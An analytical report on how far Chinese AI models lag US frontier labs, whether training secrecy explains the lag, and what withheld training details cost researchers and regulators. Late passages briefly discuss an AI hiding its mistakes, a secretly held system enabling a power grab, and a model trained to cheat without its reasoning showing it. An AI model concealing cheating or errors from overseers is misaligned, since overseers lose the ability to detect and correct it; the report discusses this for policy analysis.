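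The measured lag depends heavily on the choice of tests. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), calculated that when Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, the model was about 1.5 months behind on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index and about 5 months behind on Epoch AI's index, based on a preliminary score for the latter. Raschka's method gives 95 days. Artificial Analysis' index gives 58 percent of its weight to agents and short programming jobs, at which K3 is good. Epoch AI's also counts very hard mathematics, where K3 did worse than a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

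CAISI found similar unevenness in an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025. It solved 93 percent of the problems from one mathematics competition, slightly more than GPT-5, but fixed only 56 percent of the software faults in another test. Claude Opus 4, released five and a half months before Kimi K2 Thinking, fixed 67 percent.

Models also do better on questions that anyone can look up. DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro level with American models released about two months earlier, whereas CAISI found it about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months old. Two of the nine tests that CAISI ran on V4 Pro used questions that are not public, and on those the model fell well behind:

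| Test | Questions public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | Yes | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Yes | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | Yes | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (programming) | No | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | No | 46% | 63% | 79% |

DeepSeek may have trained on the public questions or very similar ones. Alternatively, the public tests may be too easy to separate good models, since no model can score much above 96 percent. CAISI's hacking test supports the second explanation. Its questions come from a public website, yet V4 Pro solved 32 percent of them and GPT-5.5 solved 71 percent. CAISI is part of a competing government, but it chose its tests before it saw the results, while DeepSeek chose which results to publish.

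*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis from the spring of 2026, found the same pattern across 17 tests: open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. The private figure may be somewhat too high for two reasons. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a fault in the hosting can lower the score. OpenAI also has access to most of the problems in one of the "private" tests.

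Some comparisons report a gap in scores without estimating the lag in time. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) reported how far models got in a simulated attack on a company network. K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. K3 also did not gain full control of the target program in any of 41 tasks, while the best American models did in about 20. These differences are large, but they rest on few tests and do not show how long K3's successors will need to catch up.

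Stanford University's AI Index made the gap look much smaller, reporting that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 percent in March 2026. The figure comes from Arena, a website where users see two anonymous answers and pick the better one. Ratings there were around 1,500, so 2.7 percent is about 40 points, which means users prefer the leader's answer about 56 percent of the time. The 2.7 percent figure itself means very little, because the scale has no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, users' preferences would be the same but the gap would shrink to 1.6 percent.

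A gap in scores can also change within weeks. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reported that the new Moonshot model scored 55 on the Intelligence Index in October, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that the model trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 points by 4 December. American companies had released better models in the meantime.

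Any measure that looks backwards shows how long ago the leader was at the rival's current level, but not how long the rival will need to reach the leader's current level. In July, scaling01 put K3 about 5 months behind on Epoch AI's index, but projected that Chinese labs would need nearly 9 months to match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given to selected customers in April.

All these studies also use release dates, and a lab may have a model for months before releasing it. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, and the public got Claude Fable 5, which scored about the same, on 9 June. K3.1 Pro had passed Fable 5 on Raschka's index by the time its weights came out on 4 November. The lag is 148 days from Fable 5's release, or 253 days from the first use inside Anthropic. Moonshot's staff also had K3.1 Pro before the public did, though scaling01 thinks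 Chinese labs spend less time on safety testing before release.

A lag of three to five months is a fair summary of 2026 for models people can buy. The lag between the labs' best internal models is probably longer, but nobody outside the labs can measure it.

### What the lag can reveal about secrecy

Withheld know-how is only one reason Chinese models lag. Having fewer chips and less money also slows Chinese labs, while distillation, spying and following someone else's lead help them catch up. In November, a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models.

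To isolate the effect of secrecy, we would need to know how far behind Chinese models would be if American labs published their methods:

secrecy's contribution = lag now − lag if American labs published

Secrecy could be setting China back by more than its seven-month lag if all the other factors, taken together, favour China, because China would then lead if the training details were published. If those factors do not favour China, secrecy accounts for seven months at most.

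The United States' 7.2-fold advantage in AI compute makes the assumption plausible. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the amount of new compute installed each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. If better algorithms add another factor of 3.22, effective compute grows about eightfold a year, and a country with 7.2 times less of it would be this far behind even with identical methods:

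12 × ln(7.2) / ln(2.5 × 3.22) ≈ 11 months

The average lag is only seven months, so something must be helping Chinese labs. It could be distillation, theft, their own inventions or the ease of following. How much secrecy contributes depends on how much time that help saves:

| Time saved by distillation, following and so on | Lag if American labs published | Secrecy's contribution |
|---|---|---|
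| 4 months | 7 months | None |
| 6 months | 5 months | 2 months |
| 11 months | None | 7 months |
| 13 months | China 2 months ahead | 9 months |

Nobody has measured the first column, so we can't tell from the lag alone whether secrecy explains all of it or none of it. The table also treats the causes as separate, but a lab with the full recipe would have less use for distillation, so publication would shorten the lag by less than these figures suggest. National totals are also a poor guide to a single company, which may put an unusually large share of its chips into one model.

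### American companies that faced the same secrecy

Another way to isolate the effect of secrecy is to look at American companies that were also trying to catch up. OpenAI and Anthropic don't tell Meta, xAI, Google or Amazon how they train their models either. These companies have plenty of chips and money, and no intelligence service steals for them. If one of them stays behind, that suggests that withheld know-how matters, or that the company is badly run. If it catches up quickly, secrecy cannot be much of an obstacle.

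Meta has done both. By Raschka's count, its Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in July 2024. Its next generation disappointed, and by February 2026 the company's best model was about 19 months behind the leaders' trend on Epoch AI's index. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, which scored 155.1 on that index, compared with the 155.3 that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached two months earlier. Chen (2026) reported in *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* that by October, Meta's Muse Wonder Full was ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index and behind only Claude Opus 5.5.

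Meta had chips and money throughout, so it must have lacked something else. In the summer of 2025 it set up a new lab, staffed partly with researchers from OpenAI and other leading companies. Meta released Muse Spark about nine months later. This fits the view that the leaders' know-how is valuable and that companies can acquire it by hiring people. But the new researchers may have brought good judgement rather than secrets, and Meta also changed the lab's leadership at the same time.

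xAI caught up mainly by spending. Founded in 2023, it released Grok 4 in July 2025, and the model scored 147.4 on Epoch AI's index, slightly above OpenAI's o3, which was 84 days older. GPT-5 overtook it within a month. Epoch AI's estimates, which it labels speculative, suggest that xAI had used 7.6 times as much compute for Grok 4 as OpenAI did for GPT-5. If that is roughly right, OpenAI either knew something that xAI did not or carried out its work better, and xAI made up most of the difference with chips.

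A Chinese lab could not have done that. But DeepSeek's V3.2 scored 146.5 in December 2025, almost as high as Grok 4, with less than a hundredth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates xAI used. Five months of ordinary algorithmic progress would have reduced the compute xAI needed by only a factor of 1.6. So DeepSeek hardly lacked know-how, whether it invented its methods or got some of them from American labs. However, distillation or training aimed at the tests may have raised its score.

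Even Google falls behind at times. Its Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 157 in early September 2026, which OpenAI had reached in March (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Flash was one of Google's smaller models, and in October the larger Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, the same as Claude Fable 5.1.

| Model | Released | Lag at release | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 days | Artificial Analysis |
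| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | Less than 84 days | Epoch AI |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | April 2026 | 62 days | Epoch AI |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | October 2026 | 42 days | Epoch AI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot, China) | November 2026 | 64 days | Artificial Analysis |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 175 days | Artificial Analysis |

Moonshot had far fewer chips but was about as close to the leaders as Meta and Google were, and much closer than Amazon, although Amazon built its Ergo model to be cheap rather than to lead. Release timing also explains part of a two-month lag. Anthropic and OpenAI have recently released a new model every 51 days on average, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026). An equally skilled lab would often appear a few weeks behind simply because it had not released a model recently.

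The comparison suggests that secrecy does not keep a well-funded and well-run competitor more than a few months behind for long. It is weaker evidence of how long secrecy would delay China if other routes were closed, because American secrets probably spread more easily within California than to China. American companies behind the leaders might also distil the leaders' models or get other help they don't mention.

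### Whether the lag grew as labs stopped publishing

Aschenbrenner expected the gap to widen after American labs stopped publishing training details. OpenAI stopped in March 2023, and the other leading labs followed over the next few years. If secrecy were the main cause of the lag, Chinese models should have fallen further behind since then.

The gap narrowed at first. *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap between open-weight and closed models was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. By then, GPT-4's methods had been secret for almost two years. The gap for Chinese models alone was about the same as for all open-weight models from July 2024 onwards, but notably larger before that.

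The evidence since then is mixed. The same analysis found that the gap had grown again by spring 2026. Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag for open-weight models also rose, from the three months it reported in October 2025 to four in May 2026, but that change is small given the index's wide margins of error. AISI found that the lag in hacking skill had shrunk from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months. It warned that this did not show whether open-weight models would match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

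Cloutier and colleagues see the gap between open-weight and closed models narrowing steadily. They divide the history of language models into three periods and measure how long open-weight models took to match the first leading closed model of each. Open-weight models matched GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024. They matched o1-preview after 8.5 months and Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, so the time roughly halved with each period. Cloutier and colleagues argue that "nothing stays secret forever" and that rivals identify each advance, reverse-engineer it and close the gap.

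Three periods are too few to establish a trend, and the answer depends on what counts as catching up. Raschka counts R1 as matching o1-preview after 130 days. On the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose, R1 was still 12 points behind, and DeepSeek didn't match o1-preview until its May 2025 update. They also found that GPT-5.2, which beat Opus 4.5 on their tests, went unmatched for 6 months.

Even a clear trend in the gap would not show how much secrecy contributed. The United States imposed its main chip controls in October 2022 and tightened them a year later, just as its labs were disclosing less, so either the controls or the secrecy could explain a widening gap. Chinese companies started spending heavily on language models after ChatGPT appeared, the sale of better American models gave them more to distil, and Chinese labs began publishing methods that other Chinese labs could use.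 Any of these changes could have narrowed the gap even if secrecy was holding Chinese labs back. A narrow gap may also lead to secrecy, since a company has more reason to hide its methods when rivals are close behind.

A better test would compare how long Chinese labs took to start using secret techniques with how long they took to start using published ones. Researchers would need to know when each American lab discovered a technique, whether it published it, and when Chinese labs first used it. Only the American labs know the discovery dates, and they keep them secret.

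### What a lead of a few months is worth

People who expect AI to take over AI research soon think a lead of a few months could be decisive. scaling01 cares about the gap because it "changes who controls the future". The length of task that models can complete doubles about every four months, so a model three months ahead can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long, and a model seven months ahead can handle tasks about 3.4 times as long. The lead could also grow if automated research helps the leader most, as Anthropic expects.

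This argument holds only if the leader uses those months to do something the rival can't undo by arriving later, since reaching a level of capability first does not by itself prevent others from reaching it. The lead must also last once the model is on sale, because customers can distil it.

In ordinary business, a short lead may matter little. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) argued that American labs may struggle to justify their prices if companies can get most of what they need from cheaper models. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much to use as Claude Opus 5.5, and a company that wants to automate its customer service only needs a model that is good enough. But test scores don't fully measure quality. Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, although Kimi K3 scored higher on the tests they selected.

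The security value of a lead depends on how the leading side uses it. AISI describes the lag as time to prepare. Network defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar models without safeguards. Barry estimates they have six or seven months to do this. Nobody can extend that time once the weights are public.

Some dangerous abilities don't require a leading model, however. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It found the weaknesses by studying fixes that had not yet reached users. Models from American labs had been better at hacking since April, but that lead protects Firefox users only if someone has used the time to find the flaw and the fix has reached them.

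## What outside observers lose when training details are withheld

Anyone can test a model that is for sale, which is how researchers know that Chinese models are a few months behind. But tests don't reveal how much compute a developer used, what text the model learned from or what the training cost. Outsiders depend on developers for that information, and developers have been publishing less of it.

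### What developers still publish

The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), covers models that Epoch AI considers notable, for example because they set records or researchers often cite them. Developers released 95 such models in 2025. They kept the training code private for 80 of them and made it open source for only 4, whereas in 2020 the two groups were about the same size. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of parameters, the volume of data or the length of training for several of their largest models. Stanford HAI also warns that nobody can fully substantiate recent comparisons of American and Chinese training compute, because American developers have not reported how much they use.

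Because developers withhold training details, outsiders' figures for the computation used to train the biggest models are mostly estimates. In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that had probably taken more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train. It rated only nine of these entries as high-precision. None of the nine came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which had made 19 of the 33 models.

In *Misinformation by Omission*, Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 754 notable AI models released between 2010 and early 2025. Disclosure of environmental impact peaked in 2022, when developers reported energy use or emissions for 10 percent of that year's models. By the first quarter of 2025, developers released most new models without these figures or any information outsiders could use to estimate them, such as training compute or weights.

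The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which gave OpenAI a zero for disclosing the size of GPT-4's training data, now also covers Chinese companies. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions. These are the percentages of questions about data and compute that some of them answered adequately:

| Company and model | How it acquired the data | What the data consists of | Compute, energy and hardware |
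|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 33 | 0 | 11 |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 33 | 20 | 22 |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | 17 | 20 | 11 |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 17 | 20 | 44 |
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Average of all 13 | 31 | 15 | 26 |

The average score across all 100 questions fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of that fall occurred because the researchers replaced more than half the questions and made others stricter. But some companies also stopped publishing information they had previously disclosed. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, reported its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. Only 7 companies filled in the researchers' questionnaire, down from 14, and one that declined said its team was too busy.

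Wan and colleagues conclude from IBM's perfect scores that disclosure is largely a matter of choice. IBM also has less to lose from disclosure, since it is not competing to build the most capable model. The companies thought to use the most compute disclose the least about it, as one would expect if they were protecting something valuable.

Companies also have a motive for keeping their training data secret that is unrelated to China. Authors and publishers are suing several developers for copying their work, and Wan and colleagues point out that this discourages companies from saying what they trained on. Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. This secrecy keeps a novelist from finding out whether a company used her books.

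Open-weight developers are also disclosing less about their data. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that models with disclosed training data fell from over 79 percent of open-model downloads in 2022 to 39 percent by 2025. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 open models against 24 of the Index's questions about pretraining. Only two met the standard for reporting the compute used in the final training run. Successive DeepSeek models scored 6, 6, 6, 5, 4 and 3 out of 24.

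A report that gives chip hours can still fail the standard if it doesn't explain the method or separate pretraining from later stages, so a low score doesn't mean that a developer published nothing useful. But Meta did stop publishing some information. Its paper on the first Llama model listed the data sources and the proportion drawn from each, and Meta's later papers have no equivalent breakdown.

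### How outsiders estimate training compute

Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes three ways to estimate a model's training compute when the developer has not published it. If researchers know the model's size and the amount of training data, they multiply the two, as in the calculation for DeepSeek's V3. If they know the hardware, they multiply the number of chips by their speed and the training time. If they know neither, they look at how much compute other models needed to do as well on tests.

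For GPT-4, outsiders use the hardware method. *GPT-4 Tokens*, an anonymous copy of figures that leaked in 2023, puts the training run at about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, working at 32 to 36 percent of their maximum speed. An A100 can do at most 312 trillion operations a second. Taking the middle of each range gives:

25,000 × 312 trillion × 0.34 × 95 days × 86,400 seconds ≈ 2.2 × 10^25 operations

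The ends of the ranges give 1.9 and 2.4 × 10^25, and Epoch AI arrives at 2.1 × 10^25. This narrow range reflects only the spread in the leaked numbers, so if the leak was wrong about the number of chips, the estimate is wrong too. Epoch AI uses GPT-4 as an example of its least certain category, "speculative", in which it is 90 percent confident that the true figure is within a factor of 31 of the estimate. Its list of large models puts GPT-4 one confidence category higher.

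Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. From this, Epoch AI estimated that training took between 1.1 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations, a ninefold range. Epoch AI also used satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona, among other evidence, to estimate that OpenAI had trained GPT-4.5 on between 40,000 and 100,000 H100 chips for between 90 and 165 days. Those figures imply a total of between 3.6 million and 16.5 million chip-days.

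The method based on test scores assumes that a model was trained with ordinary efficiency. When Epoch AI tried it on models whose compute was known, it was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. It overestimated the compute behind DeepSeek's V2, an unusually efficient model, by a factor of 4.6. Outside observers using this method would therefore think that a lab with a secret way of saving compute had more chips than it does.

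Withholding training details makes it harder to work out how much secret know-how is worth. At the 3.22-fold annual rate of algorithmic progress, a tenfold error in a compute estimate is as large as two years of progress. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) tried to measure how much of the leaders' performance comes from know-how and how much from scale. It could find only one source for the size and training data of large proprietary models, a website's estimates. It also left out reasoning models because it had no data on the compute they use for reasoning.

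### The leak about GPT-4

SemiAnalysis published the best-known report on GPT-4's design in July 2023. Part of its argument relied only on what customers could see. A standard model has to read all its parameters from memory to write each token. For a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each, that means reading 2 trillion bytes per token. Eight H100 chips, the usual number in one machine, can together read about 27 trillion bytes a second, so such a model could write at most 13 tokens a second on that machine. Yet OpenAI was serving GPT-4 at a comfortable reading speed, on older and slower chips and at a low price. SemiAnalysis concluded that GPT-4 uses only some of its parameters for each token, which makes it a mixture of experts like V3.

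The reasoning is good, but it depends on GPT-4 having more than a trillion parameters, and customers could not see the parameter count. Mixture-of-experts models with one trillion and three trillion parameters can run equally fast if they use the same number of parameters for each token. Somebody had to supply the total size, and OpenAI has not confirmed it.

The leaked numbers have since become a standard reference. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (December 2025), Lee measured a Microsoft data centre's capacity in multiples of GPT-4's training run, using the leak's training time of 90 to 100 days. Repetition makes such a figure look better established, although nobody has added any evidence. It may well be right, but a historian or legislator who finds it in a dozen places is probably still relying on the same few people who leaked it in 2023.

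A rival with an informant at OpenAI would be much better off than an outside observer. According to *GPT-4 Tokens*, the chips ran so far below their maximum speed partly because failures kept forcing OpenAI to restart the training from saved copies. An outsider can only repeat that claim, but a rival that hired an engineer from the run could learn what failed, how the team fixed it and which fixes made things worse. A spy who copied the logs would also know that they were genuine, whereas outsiders can't tell a real leak from a plausible fake.

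### What the public, researchers and legislators miss

When companies don't publish figures, inaccurate estimates spread. In 2019, researchers estimated that one elaborate procedure for designing a language model would emit as much carbon dioxide as five cars do in their lifetimes. Newspapers reported this as the emissions from training an AI model. The figure was far too high for most models of the time, since the same study included a training run that emitted only 26 pounds. Meta has since reported 40 times as much for its Llama 3 models, so the figure is also far too low for today's largest models. Luccioni and colleagues looked at 100 news articles about ChatGPT's energy use and found the five-car comparison in 9 percent of them. Three-quarters of the articles gave an energy estimate for a single query without mentioning that it was uncertain or, in some cases, where it came from.

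Bad estimates can also hurt companies, when people believe a model pollutes more than it does. A company can correct that error at any time by publishing the true figure, but residents who want to know why electricity bills are rising near a data centre don't have the company's figures.

Researchers can't tell whether a model scored well on a test because it is capable or because it was trained on the questions. Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests whose results it reported. Islam and Zaman found the same for all 41 open models, including those released with most of their training data. Even a government laboratory has to keep its own test questions private to avoid this problem, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

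Legislators have trouble telling whom their laws cover. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, and puts extra duties on its developer. Epoch AI listed 33 models as above this threshold and had another 22 that it thought were below it but could not rule out. Developers must notify the European Commission when a model crosses the threshold, so the regulator should know. But a member of the European Parliament who wanted to check the regulator's work would have to rely on estimates like those for GPT-4.

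Legislators can also object publicly, but only when they know that something is missing. When Google was slow to publish its documentation for Gemini 2.5, British lawmakers questioned whether it had broken its public commitments, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). However, nobody outside OpenAI could ask about the 2023 break-in until a newspaper reported it.

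The American government is better placed than the public because it can ask companies for information in confidence. Several small, voluntary programmes already let companies share information with the National Security Agency and CAISI. Toner told the Senate in April that Congress and the executive branch still have little visibility into frontier development. This is partly the government's choice because, as she added, it could require more information through existing powers such as the Defense Production Act, a law for steering private industry in the interest of national security.

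### What wartime secrecy did to American invention

The closest measurement of how secrecy harms the country that imposes it comes from the Second World War. In *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (2019), the economist Daniel Gross studied more than 11,000 patent applications that the US Patent Office placed under secrecy orders. An order stopped the office from examining the application and barred the inventor from disclosing the invention or applying for a patent abroad. The government used the orders most in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials, and lifted nearly all of them when the war ended.

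Gross found that the orders seem to have kept the technology out of public view. They also held back commercial use of the inventions and made it harder for others to build on them. Companies moved their patenting away from the affected fields, and the shift lasted until at least 1960, about 15 years after the government lifted the orders.

The study did not measure what foreign governments learned. Julius Rosenberg, an American engineer who spied for Moscow, gave the Soviets a proximity fuze, one of the war's most closely guarded electronic devices. The orders could not have prevented that, since they only worked on people who obeyed them.

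Unlike the wartime inventors, AI companies choose secrecy and profit from it, so it probably doesn't drive them out of the field. The effect on other people's inventions is more likely to apply to AI, because a university researcher can't improve a method she has never seen. After DeepSeek published R1's recipe, researchers elsewhere built on it within months.

Whether this delay is a loss depends on what one wants from AI research. Horowitz thinks faster innovation at home is the reason to publish. Someone who fears that AI is already advancing too quickly might welcome the delay, since publishing would speed up every developer, including careless ones. Both can accept Gross's findings and still disagree about whether to publish.

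### Whether overseers need the recipe

Much of what overseers want to know is not a training detail at all. Toner gave the Senate a list of what developers should share:

- the results of tests of a model's abilities and risks
- the goals and rules that the developer trains the model to follow
- the developer's reasons for believing that its precautions are good enough
- how far the developer already uses AI to automate its own research
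- warnings from employees, with legal protection for those who give them

She then pointed out that this overlaps little with the companies' trade secrets, such as architectures, training recipes and full datasets. She opposes forcing companies to disclose anything that would damage their competitiveness. If she is right, a developer could keep its algorithmic insights secret and still tell the public most of what people need to know to judge the risks.

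Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, argues more strongly for openness in the project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He guessed that the public typically hears about a new capability three to nine months after it first exists inside a lab. The delay for Claude Mythos Preview is consistent with that guess, since Anthropic's staff had it three and a half months before the public got a model that scored about the same. Kokotajlo expects companies to keep the first AGI secret for longer while they use it to build something stronger.

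A few dozen people would then have to decide whether the system could be trusted. They would be in a hurry, they would have reasons to believe that their own precautions had worked, and a mistake could be irreversible if the AI tried to hide it. If the system did work as intended, the same small group would control something that could help it seize power. Kokotajlo used to oppose openness because he thought it would intensify the race. He changed his mind because he now expects rivals to race as hard as they can anyway, and the Chinese government to find out anyway. The Manhattan Project, he notes, kept its secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. (The War Department did brief a few congressional leaders in 1944.)

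He wants companies to publish their best internal test scores, give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models they use internally, and explain publicly why they think those models are safe. These requests are again mostly not for training details. He would keep the weights from terrorists. He accepts that bad actors would learn some things sooner, but thinks companies and the White House will exaggerate this drawback.

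He goes too far in assuming that rivals learn nothing important from such announcements. Every other lab learned what to look for from OpenAI's announcement of o1, even though it gave few details. If a company had to publish internal scores months before a release, its rivals could start looking months earlier. A Chinese lab with a good source inside the company would gain nothing from this, but one without such a source would benefit, as would weaker competitors elsewhere.

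Toner's division is also imperfect, because a few training details bear directly on safety. Suppose a developer penalised a model whenever its written reasoning mentioned cheating. The model might have learned to cheat without mentioning it, and an outsider who didn't know about the penalty would be too reassured by reasoning that didn't mention cheating. Overlap between training data and test questions is another such detail. A developer could disclose either fact in a sentence, without explaining how to build the model.

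Training compute figures are a harder case. They don't reveal any technique, and a state that can estimate chip counts from satellite images probably has a fair idea of them already. But a rival that knows both a model's compute and its test scores can calculate how efficient the developer's methods are. If OpenAI announced that it had trained a leading model with a tenth of the expected compute, Chinese labs would know that such a large saving was possible. A range, such as "between 10^26 and 10^27 operations", would be enough for most public purposes and reveal much less.

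A developer can disclose details that are too sensitive to publish to a regulator in confidence, but spies could steal them from the regulator too. Toner notes that the information is already on the company's own computers, where it is vulnerable to espionage, so the relevant risk is the one added by a second copy. If a company has a 30 percent chance of losing a secret to a foreign state in a given year, and the regulator has an independent 5 percent chance, the combined risk is 1 − 0.7 × 0.95, or 33.5 percent, which is not much higher. If the company's own risk is only 1 percent, telling the regulator raises it to about 6 percent. Confidential reporting therefore adds the least risk while companies guard their secrets badly, and regulators would need much better security if companies improved theirs.

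Toner also describes an arrangement in which an outside auditor works in the company's offices under a non-disclosure agreement. The auditor would not have to take a copy away, and could publish only a confirmation that a compute figure is true or that test questions were not in the training data. But each auditor is one more person who knows the secret, and could be bribed or hired like any of the company's engineers.
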